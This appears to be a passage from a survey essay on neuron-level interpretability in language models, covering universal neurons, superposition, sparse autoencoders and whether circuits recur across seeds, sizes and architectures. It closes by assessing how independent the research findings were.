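To find the sentiment neuron, one had to have labelled reviews and think of sentiment. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, wanted a way to find important neurons without deciding beforehand what they might do. They guessed that if a property matters for translation, separately trained models will each develop a neuron for it. Their method had four steps:

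1. They trained 18 recurrent models. Three translated English into each of Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and three just reproduced the English input.
2. They ran the models on the same text and recorded the activations of the 500 neurons in the encoder's top layer.
3. They scored each neuron by its strongest correlation with any neuron in another model, ignoring the sign.
4. They set neurons to zero, starting from either the top or the bottom of the ranking, and measured translation quality.

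The score in step 3 is

score(i) = max |ρ(xᵢ, xⱼ)|

where *j* runs over all neurons in the other models and ρ is the correlation between two neurons' activations. Erasing the top 50 neurons cost 15 to 20 BLEU points, while erasing the bottom 50 cost only 2 or 3.

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, tested whether high variance in activation could explain why some neurons both correlate well between models and matter more. They ranked neurons by variance within a single model. The top 50 overlapped by less than 10% with the top 50 from the comparison between models, and erasing the high-variance neurons did less damage.

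Many of the highest-ranked neurons in the translation models track simple properties. In one English–Spanish model, the word's position in the sentence explained 92% of the variance of one neuron, and the identity of the current word explained 94% of the variance of another. Other neurons responded to text in parentheses, dates or plural nouns. One was strongly active on numbers at the start of a sentence but not elsewhere, so it probably detects numbered lists, which linguists would be unlikely to have labelled.

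A neuron in an English–Arabic model distinguished present from past tense. It classified "held" as past, so it didn't rely only on the ending "-ed", but it also responded weakly to "videos" and "punishments", apparently because their final "s" resembles a verb ending. Its best matches in the other two English–Arabic models had correlations of 0.66 and 0.57. In the three models that only copied English, the strongest correlation was 0.33 in absolute value. Copying a sentence doesn't require knowing its tense, so weaker matches in those models are expected if the neuron is used for translation.

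### Changing the tense of a translation

Bau and colleagues then tried to control translations by setting neurons by hand. For this they picked neurons with a classifier trained on labelled translations, so the experiment doesn't test their ranking. If μ₁ is a neuron's average activation for the original property and μ₂ its average for the desired one, they set it to

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

With β = −1, the neuron gets its usual activation for the desired property, and a more negative β pushes it further. These were the best success rates for translation into Spanish:

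| Change | Neurons set | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Grammatical number | 5 | 37% |
| Grammatical gender | 5 | 21% |

A change counted as a success if the translated word had the desired property. When changing past to present, most failures left no tensed word at all (311 of 1,225 cases), while only 85 cases stayed in the past. The best setting for tense lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points. Changing more than five neurons didn't improve the results for gender, and Bau and colleagues suspect that the models spread number and gender over more neurons than tense.

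Dalvi and colleagues measured this spread by training a linear classifier on labelled words and counting the neurons it relied on most. Small closed classes of words generally needed few neurons, while open classes needed many. Months of the year took only a couple, but nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) applied this approach to pretrained transformers and again found that verbs were spread across many neurons and interjections were concentrated in a few. The models' lower layers had more neurons specialised in words, and their higher layers had more specialised in syntax.

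The classifier's accuracy should be interpreted cautiously. For English parts of speech in the translation model, it scored 93.5% with all neurons and 89.1% when retrained on the top tenth, but giving each word its most common tag scores 91.6%. A network could therefore do well on this test mostly by storing which word it has just processed. The classifier also reached 80.6% when retrained on the bottom tenth of neurons, so the information was hardly confined to a few specialised neurons.

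### Encoded information and used information

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, raised two objections to ranking neurons with probes. They tested the rankings on multilingual BERT, using 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer.

Researchers had judged a ranking of neurons by how well a probe did with only the top ones, which confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. In about half the combinations, one type of probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than another type did with its own ranking. One of the two probes tended to memorise each word's label, which helps most when the property belongs to a small set of common words.

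Their other objection applies a general worry about probes to single neurons: the model may not use what they encode. To test this, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top neurons and measured the effect on the model's word predictions for the property in question. They also added a ranking that needs no probe at all:

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

Here q(z) is the average vector of all words whose property has the value *z*, such as singular, and the sum runs over pairs of values. Neurons with the largest entries in *r* rank first. This crude ranking did not excel when evaluated with probes, but it was better than both probe-based rankings at picking neurons that the model used. The information the neurons encoded overlapped with the information the model used, but the two were not the same.

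This objection applies to a list of neurons that predict part-of-speech tags, but much less to the sentiment and tense experiments, because in those changing the neuron changed the output. Dalvi and colleagues had already seen a hint of the problem when they found that erasing the neurons most useful for tagging hurt translation less than erasing the neurons that were most alike across models.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

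Circuits research took up the method of comparing models six years later. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, cite Bau and colleagues among their inspirations. They compared the activations of all feed-forward neurons over 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting points.

They also added a baseline that the translation study lacked. With tens of thousands of neurons to choose from, the best match will look fairly good by chance. They therefore mixed the activations in each layer of the other model with a random matrix, which removes anything special about single neurons, and looked for the best match again. A neuron's score is the difference, averaged over the other four models:

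excess correlation = best match among real neurons − best match among mixed ones

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its average best match among real neurons exceeded its average best match among mixed ones by more than 0.5. A neuron that averages 0.80 among real neurons and 0.25 among mixed ones has an excess of 0.55, so it qualifies. They acknowledged that they had no principled reason for choosing this threshold.

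In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was 4.16% in the smallest GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia 160M. Gurnee and colleagues wondered whether larger models have fewer universal neurons, but Pythia 160M is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, so size can't be the whole explanation.

The universal neurons are unusual in other ways too. They tend to have large weights and to be inactive most of the time, with occasional strong activations, as one would expect of a detector for something specific. Most of those that Gurnee and colleagues examined fall into a few families:

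| Family | Active when | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token | The current token is a particular word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet | The token is a certain letter or starts with it (18 of 26 letters) | A subclass of the single-token neurons |
| Previous-token | The token before has some property, such as containing a comma | Mostly layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | The token is at certain places in the text | Layers 0 to 2 |
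| Syntax | The token is a negation, a plural or a certain verb form | No particular depth |
| Topic | The text is about medicine, say, or a place in Canada | – |

As Gurnee and colleagues note, the syntax neurons resemble those that Dalvi and colleagues had reported. The test for position neurons comes from Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis's 2023 study of the OPT decoders, which recorded only whether each neuron was active. In some early layers of the largest OPT model, more than 70% of neurons were never active on a large and varied collection of text. Many of the others detected single tokens or short sequences. The output weights of these detectors often suppressed the token that had activated them, which supports the earlier hint that some neurons erase information from the residual stream.

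### Neurons defined by what they do

Gurnee and colleagues also sorted neurons by their output weights, much as Geva and colleagues had done with memory values. Oddly, the late neurons that lower the scores of a set of tokens, such as years, are active far more often when the next token belongs to that set. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the outputs of several neurons are separate, slightly wrong estimates of whether a year comes next, and that adding these estimates gives a better one.

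A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had large output weights but hardly favoured any word over another. It seems to control how confident the model is. The final layer normalisation divides the residual vector by its size, so when the neuron adds a long vector that points away from all the word vectors, every word's score shrinks. For example, halving scores of 2, 1 and 0 changes the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, without changing their order. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed this neuron at high values, the predictions became less certain on average. In some cases raising it had the opposite effect, so this explanation is incomplete.

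Other neurons switch attention heads off. One in layer 4 makes a head in layer 5 attend more to the start token, and removing the neuron's contribution made the head's output larger. The median head in GPT-2 medium takes a vector from the start token that is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens, so attending to the start token adds little to the head's output. This is the no-op described earlier, and here a neuron controls it.

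Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the smallest GPT-2 through training. The share of neurons that were universal, measured against one other model at a time, rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and more than 80% of universal neurons stayed universal from one checkpoint to the next. Setting all the universal neurons to zero disrupted the predictions much more than doing the same to all the others, even though the others make up about 95% of the total. The first layer accounts for a disproportionate part of this effect. Replacing the neurons with their average activations, instead of zero, would be a useful check.

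Even so, most neurons have no close counterpart in the same model trained from a different random seed. Gurnee and colleagues took this as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. The standard example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons are like this, a label such as "cat neuron" is wrong much of the time.

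NLP researchers found a related problem in BERT. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that activated a neuron most and often saw a clear pattern, but sentences from a different dataset suggested a different pattern for the same neuron. They called this an interpretability illusion. It could affect any study that labels neurons from their top examples, including Geva's, because a narrow dataset can make a neuron appear to have only one job.

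Circuits researchers mostly explained polysemantic neurons by superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons and represents each concept by activating two of them. There are six possible pairs, so four neurons can represent six concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
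| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose four neurons represent six concepts, A to F, and each concept activates a different pair of neurons. Neuron 1 is active for A, B and C, which may be unrelated. When only one concept is present, the active pair identifies it. But A and F together activate all four neurons, as do B and E or C and D, so these combinations can't be told apart. Superposition is therefore useful only if concepts are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

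One response was to change the model. In 2022, Elhage and other researchers at Anthropic replaced the usual nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers with a softmax linear unit, which multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Two neurons with inputs of 4 and 1 get activations of about 3.8 and 0.05, so the function barely changes the strong input and nearly removes the weak one. Four neurons that each have an input of 1 get only 0.25 each, so the function penalises spreading a concept over many neurons. The share of neurons for which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%, with no loss of performance. But the researchers suspected that the change also made some other concepts harder to find, so the increase may overstate the improvement in interpretability.

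### Dictionary learning in both communities

The other response was to leave the model unchanged and undo the superposition afterwards with dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders. In the example above, a good dictionary would have six directions, one for each pair of neurons.

Yun and colleagues applied this to BERT's vectors in 2021. Some of the directions they found corresponded to one sense of an ambiguous word, mostly in the lower layers, and others to longer patterns in a sentence. Work by Anthropic made the approach popular among circuits researchers in 2023. Anthropic's researchers said that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, and they used a sparse autoencoder to break up the neuron activations of a small language model. Their basic idea was the same as Yun's, but they used a different method to find the dictionary, and Yun's vectors came from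 the residual stream instead of the neurons.

By then, single neurons looked like a poor unit of analysis. In Anthropic's study, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project the same year used a language model to write explanations of neurons, and about 1.7% of them counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

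### The return to neurons in 2026

Opinion began to shift in 2026, when Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as sparse autoencoder features. If so, a sparse autoencoder is no longer needed to keep an explanation short.

In October, Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find that evidence at OpenAI. Cammarata argued that the neurons in the last layers of InceptionV1 looked incoherent because of flaws in its architecture and weak tools. With ordinary architectural improvements and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became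 easy to interpret. According to a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage in *Media Monitor* (2026), the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. Cammarata attributes apparent mixtures to a neuron's job branching out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might call the neuron polysemantic.

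This is a plausible story, but the 90% depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata concedes that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on how one groups related things, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. The figure is also very far from the result of the blind test by Ye and colleagues, in which most neurons had no recognisable job. Better tools and a larger model may explain some of that gap, and so may knowing what one hopes to find, since Geva's annotators saw concepts even in random vectors. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts our understanding of the best models' inner workings at under 0.01%.

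*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper co-authored by Cammarata, provides firmer numbers. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen blocks to zero raised the loss by just 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used the description to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether the neuron would be active in a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, so a vague description could score well. In a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. That test covered only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

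A small share of active neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token. From the smallest Gemma 3 to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In Goodfire's own test model, counting an always-active block that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched raised the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Interpreting all the neurons behind a single prediction would therefore be an enormous job, and a bigger one in bigger models, though these results don't show that individual neurons are hard to interpret.

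In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked what a neuron adds instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John", a word that the automatic description of its inputs doesn't mention. This makes sense if each neuron is a pair of a memory key and a value, because the key can match several patterns while the value stays the same.

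A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The contributions were read with the Jacobian lens, which could miss a second concept that has no single-token name. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons that can still be interpreted, which weakens one of the main reasons for giving up on neurons as units of analysis.

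In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their inputs and outputs, without any training, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

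## Whether the same structures recur across training runs, sizes and architectures

Two communities described the same structure, but this is only indirect evidence that transformers in general have it. A more direct test is to look for the structure in several models that differ in a known way. Such a test can support three claims: that the models make similar predictions, that they contain the same type of component (such as a previous-token head), or that they use the same algorithm, even if different parts carry out its steps.

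One claim can hold without the others. Attention sinks, for example, recur across transformers that produce them in different ways.

### Similar behaviour

A random seed is a number that determines a model's starting weights and usually the order of its training texts. Retraining a model with a different seed shows which results depend on chance. The MultiBERTs are 25 versions of the smaller BERT trained with different seeds. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a similar collection of decoders, with ten runs of Pythia at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters.

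They compared the runs' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, models of the same size had similar accuracy, apart from two of the 50 runs, whose loss had spiked during training. But the runs often got different questions right. From step 10,000 onwards, κ between runs, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only about 0.5. If four answers are equally common, two unrelated models agree on 25% of questions, and two with a κ of 0.5 agree on 62.5%.

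Predictions of ordinary words agree more closely, even across architectures. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained 18 models on the same data, with six seeds each for a transformer, Mamba and RWKV. Mamba is a state-space model, which compresses earlier text into a state of fixed size instead of attending to each earlier token. RWKV is a modern recurrent network. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, any two models' log probabilities for the same words had a correlation of at least 0.93.

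This is less impressive than it sounds, because after 80 steps a model has probably learned little beyond how common each word is. Across all the models Michaelov and colleagues studied, word frequency, short word sequences and similarity to the context explained up to 98% of the variation in these log probabilities. Models could track the same three factors and still work quite differently inside.

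### Matching attention heads between runs

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, looked inside the models. They trained about 1,200 small decoders in 26 configurations, with 50 seeds for most configurations and five for those the size of the smallest GPT-2. To compare two heads, they treated each attention map as a long list of numbers and computed the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no overlap. A head's stability is the similarity of its best match in the same layer of another run, averaged over the other runs:

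stability(h) = average over runs of max over h′ of similarity(h, h′)

In an eight-layer model, average head stability was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were also the least stable in other deep models. When Bali and colleagues let heads match across layers, most heads still matched best with heads at a similar depth. Changing how training applied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made heads more stable with almost no effect on the model's performance.

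The absolute scores are hard to interpret because some similarity between heads is guaranteed. On a text of three tokens, a head that always attends to the current token and one that always attends to the previous token have a similarity of 0.33, because the first token can attend only to itself. This overlap shrinks as texts get longer, which may partly explain why stability fell with longer prompts. Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads, but they measured the two on different scales, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

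A head with no close match in another run might still be of a known type. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for previous-token heads in 36 Pythia models, nine at each of four sizes, and tracked the highest average attention that any head in each model gave to the previous token. This maximum began to rise at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes, and slightly earlier in larger models. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds and 0.95 between sizes, though any two curves that rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly.

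The location varied more. In the smallest Pythia, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. So this type of head recurs reliably, but its location in one model may not match its location in another. Trott measured only attention, not whether the heads have the same function. The low share of universal neurons suggests that single neurons recur much less often.

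### Different circuits for the same small task

Algorithms are easier to compare in networks small enough to understand almost completely. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on mathematical groups, such as the rotations of a clock hand or the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Given two elements of a group, the network has to output the result of applying one after the other.

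For a clock with *n* hours, this means adding *a* and *b* and starting again at zero after *n* − 1. A network can do this by giving each possible answer *c* the score

score(c) = Σₖ 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c) / n)

where *k* runs over one or more whole numbers, called frequencies. On a clock with five hours, the scores are:

| Frequencies used | Right answer | One hour off | Two hours off |
|---|---|---|---|
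| k = 1 | 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 |
| k = 2 | 2 | −1.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 4 | −1 | −1 |

Either frequency alone is enough, and using both widens the gap. Each frequency is effectively a separate circuit running the same algorithm. For other groups, a similar method represents the elements as matrices and multiplies them.

Chughtai and colleagues found this algorithm in all 56 networks they examined, which covered seven groups, two architectures (a transformer and a simpler feed-forward network) and four seeds. But networks trained on the same group used different frequencies or matrices, and learned them in different orders. Of 50 further networks that learned to reorder five objects, most used two of the six available sets of matrices, some used more, and none used the largest set.

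Chughtai and colleagues use "weak universality" to mean that networks share an algorithm and "strong universality" to mean that they share circuits. Their results support the weak form and contradict the strong one. The algorithm may not explain everything the networks do, though. In the transformers trained on 118-hour clock arithmetic, keeping only what the algorithm predicts raised the average loss from almost zero to 0.26. Guessing would give a loss of 4.8, so the algorithm explains most, but not all, of these transformers' performance.

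It is also hard to show that a network uses one particular algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to detect when exactly one of two inputs is true. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every candidate circuit. Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and two different algorithms both passed a strict causal test in the same network. Two networks that pass a test for the same algorithm might therefore each pass a test for another one, and language models are too large for anyone to check all the alternatives.

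### One circuit over training and across sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. At each training snapshot, they looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on each of four tasks, including indirect object identification.

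The same types of head appeared at similar times in models of different sizes. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion training tokens, and name movers between 2 and 8 billion. Individual heads didn't always keep the same function. In Pythia 160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but the model continued to do the task.

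To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues used path patching on the indirect object circuit in models from 160 million parameters up. For each step, such as the S-inhibition heads steering the name movers, they calculated

share = effect of disrupting the expected heads / effect of disrupting all heads that could contribute

The shares were generally above 50% and stayed fairly stable after the circuit formed. They were above 70% for the heads that directly change the names' scores. This is good evidence that the main steps persist when individual heads change, but with a share of 50%, other routes could still contribute substantially. Tigges and colleagues counted only heads that had already passed a test for the expected role, so a new kind of head would show up only as a lower share. They tested one model family and checked the algorithm for only one of the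 four tasks.

The details also differ between models. The circuit in Pythia 160M lacks duplicate-token heads, which the circuits in larger Pythia models have. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a word that has already appeared, hurt performance in GPT-2 by lowering the score of the correct name, but help on the same task in Pythia by lowering the score of the wrong one.

Some apparent differences between circuits may come from the test sentences, because circuits found in the same model with different inputs can have different members. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares such circuits in Pythia models. It reports that previous-token heads are over-represented among the heads the circuits share, and that in Pythia 1.4B the circuits share all 25 heads with the induction pattern.

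### Transformers and state-space models

Mamba has no attention heads, so it can't contain the same components as a transformer, but it might represent similar things or use similar algorithms. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia 160M with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model trained on the same text. They trained sparse autoencoders on both models and matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

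Pythia features had an average correlation of 0.74 with their closest matches in Mamba, which has a different architecture. The average was 0.76 between two Pythia models with different seeds, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore seems to matter little more than changing the seed. However, Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates to match. The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those active on a single token. Matching features tended to lie at the same relative depth, while neurons showed almost no similarity.

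Wang and colleagues also traced induction in Mamba. Mamba links neighbouring tokens with a short convolution, which mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it, instead of a previous-token head. The link forms one token position later than in a transformer, and the state in layer 17 of 24 carries it forward. Wang and colleagues saw the same delay in a preliminary analysis of indirect object identification but couldn't explain it.

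In experiments on small models, different architectures at first seem to use different algorithms. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained seven architectures to recall pairs. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 C", for example, the model should output "3". They replaced the first "C" with another letter, which stopped the model from answering correctly, and then restored the original vector at one position just before the second layer. The table gives the percentage probability of the right answer for the largest version of each of four architectures.

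| Architecture | Normal | "C" replaced | Restored at "3" | Restored at the final "C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

In the transformer and in Based, which alternates convolutions with a cheaper form of attention, the first layer stores the link at "3" and the second retrieves it. In Mamba and DeltaNet, the first layer has already moved the answer to the final "C". The two pairs of models therefore route the information differently, although the better models have similar accuracy.

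Arora and colleagues looked inside Mamba's layer and found that its short convolution links the paired items before the state retrieves the link. Mamba couldn't learn the task without a convolution spanning at least two tokens. On a harder task, where the paired items needn't be neighbours, it could learn without convolutions, and it then used two layers much as a transformer does. So whether Mamba and a transformer use the same algorithm depends on whether the steps must happen in the same layers and positions or only in the same order.

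In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) found the same mechanism, which they call gather-and-aggregate, in four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: a transformer (Llama 3.1), two Mamba-type models and a hybrid. One head condenses each part of the text, such as an answer option, into its last token, and a later head picks out the relevant part. The Mamba-type models did this less sharply and needed more heads. One of them, Llamba, was trained to imitate Llama, so it isn't an independent case.

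In a version of Llama cut down to 4 billion parameters, removing one gather head lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU from 66% to 24%, about the level of guessing. Scores on tests of knowledge hardly changed. But this version had no layers after the two critical ones and only one head in each of those two, so little remained that could compensate. Bick and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Arora and colleagues to the difference between shallow models on artificial tasks and pretrained models on ordinary ones.

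### Encoders and decoders with the same training data

The most relevant comparison for BERT and GPT-2 would be between an encoder and a decoder of the same size trained on the same data. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) provides such pairs, which differ only in their attention and training task. A limited search found no study comparing attention heads or circuits in these pairs.

Such a study would rule out data and size as explanations, but it couldn't separate the effect of attention from that of the training task, because the pairs differ in both. Separating them would require a third kind of model, such as one that fills in blanks but can attend only to earlier tokens.

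The table combines these results with earlier ones. A dash marks a case that none of these studies tested directly.

| Structure | Other seeds | Later in training | Other sizes | State-space models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Yes, but in varying layers | Yes | Yes, from 14M to 410M | A convolution can do the same job |
| Syntactic heads | – | – | Yes, in two sizes of BERT | – |
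| Induction | – | Yes | Yes | Similar steps in different parts |
| Indirect object circuit | – | Same main steps, changing heads | Same main steps, from 160M to 2.8B | Early look only |
| Attention sinks | – | Yes | Yes, but mechanisms differ between model families | – |
| Readable middle layers | – | – | Depends on the model family and the lens | – |
| Feed-forward memories | Layers match between BERT models after vocabulary projection | – | Yes, in GPT-2 | – |
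| Order of processing | Matching heads lie at similar depths | – | Broad stages in GPT-2 and Pythia | Matching features lie at similar relative depths |
| Single neurons | About 1–5% match | Most universal neurons persist | A small share match between seeds at each size tested | Almost none match |

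## How independent the findings were and what their agreement proves

Two groups of researchers may report the same structure because it is real, because one group learned of it from the other, or because both made the same mistake. Reference lists and dates are evidence about who knew of whose work, but they can't rule out a shared mistake, since two groups unaware of each other may still use the same flawed method.

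### Who knew of whose work

Citations are imperfect evidence, because researchers may know a paper without citing it or add a citation after finishing their experiments. But the two communities could easily have missed each other's work. Circuits researchers discussed results on Slack and Discord and at invitation-only workshops, and many NLP researchers were unaware of them, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. Popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language models in 2021 or 2022, after most of the BERT studies.

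The circuits researchers did know the earlier work on attention heads. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their study "follows the lead of several previous papers" on the subject. They mentioned research linking heads to grammar and referred readers to the BERTology survey by Rogers and colleagues. They saw the main difference as their goal of explaining a computation from end to end instead of describing attention patterns. They therefore identified previous-token heads with knowledge of the earlier work, although they used new models and a new kind of analysis. Induction heads have no counterpart in the BERT studies, so they are not a case of agreement.

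The no-op finding is less clearly independent. Elhage and colleagues noted that Kobayashi and colleagues had "also recently introduced" the weighting of attention by vector length. The word "also" suggests that Elhage's group had the idea separately, but they knew of Kobayashi's paper by the time they published.

Xiao and colleagues look much more independent. They do not cite Clark's study of BERT or the papers by Vig and Belinkov, Kobayashi and colleagues, and Elhage and colleagues. They present BERT's high attention to [SEP] as their own finding, four years after Clark measured it. But they credit Bondarenko and colleagues, who studied the same behaviour in BERT, with a similar observation, so the idea may have reached them indirectly. They were also working outside both communities, on running models efficiently on long texts.

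The logit lens also seems to have two separate origins. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist reported having "not seen" the observation made elsewhere and described other research as focused mostly on attention. Geva and colleagues used the same projection four months later and don't cite the post, even in their September 2021 revision, which cites other work from the same year. The circuits community, by contrast, took up the idea directly. Elhage and colleagues discuss the logit lens and say their own approach rests on a similar observation.

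For feed-forward neurons, the links are explicit. In their study of universal neurons, Gurnee and colleagues cite both of Geva's papers for the idea that neurons form memories that promote words. They also name Bau's work on translation models among their inspirations, together with two studies that didn't involve language models. The formula for a neuron's effect on word scores follows from algebra. Anyone who multiplies the neuron's output weights by the output matrix will get it, so two groups deriving the same formula isn't evidence about what models learn. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that most of their mathematical observations aren't new.

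In the table, "independent" means the later work shows no direct sign of drawing on the earlier work. "Partly informed" means the later researchers knew of related work but had their own starting point, and "continuation" means they set out to extend the earlier work.

| Finding | Earlier work | Later work | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that follow position | Raganato and Tiedemann, Voita, Clark | Elhage and colleagues | They credit earlier papers on attention heads | Partly informed |
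| Heads that follow grammar or reference | Clark, Voita, Htut | Indirect object study by Wang and colleagues | Circuits researchers had discussed grammatical heads a year earlier | Partly informed |
| No-op attention | Clark, Vig and Belinkov, Kobayashi | Elhage and colleagues | They credit Kobayashi with the same weighting | Partly informed |
| Attention sinks | Clark, Vig and Belinkov, Kobayashi | Xiao and colleagues | They cite none of the three, but an indirect link is possible | Independent |
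| Readable middle layers | *interpreting GPT* | Geva and colleagues | They don't cite the post | Independent |
| Neurons that promote words | Geva and colleagues, in 2020 and 2022 | Gurnee and colleagues | They cite both papers | Partly informed |
| Order of processing | Tenney, Jawahar | Lad and colleagues | They cite NLP studies that removed or rearranged layers | Partly informed |
| Neurons that recur across models | Bau and colleagues | Gurnee and colleagues | They name Bau's work as an inspiration | Continuation |

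### What a second report adds

Suppose that a structure is as likely to be real as not. A study has a 0.9 chance of reporting it if it is real and a 0.3 chance if it isn't. These numbers are only illustrative. One report multiplies the odds by

0.9 / 0.3 = 3

Suppose the odds that a finding is true start at 1:1, and one study's report of it multiplies them by 3, to 3:1, or a probability of 75%. If a second study makes its errors independently, its report multiplies the odds by 3 again, to 9:1, or 90%. If the two studies share all their errors, the second was bound to repeat the first, so its report leaves the odds at 3:1.

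| Errors of the second study | Chance of repeating a true report | Chance of repeating a false report | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9 | 0.3 | 90% |
| Partly shared | 0.9 | 0.6 | 82% |
| Fully shared | 1 | 1 | 75% |

One good test can provide stronger evidence than two mediocre ones. A study with only a 0.05 chance of reporting a structure that isn't there multiplies the odds that the structure is real by 18, which by itself gives a probability of 95%.

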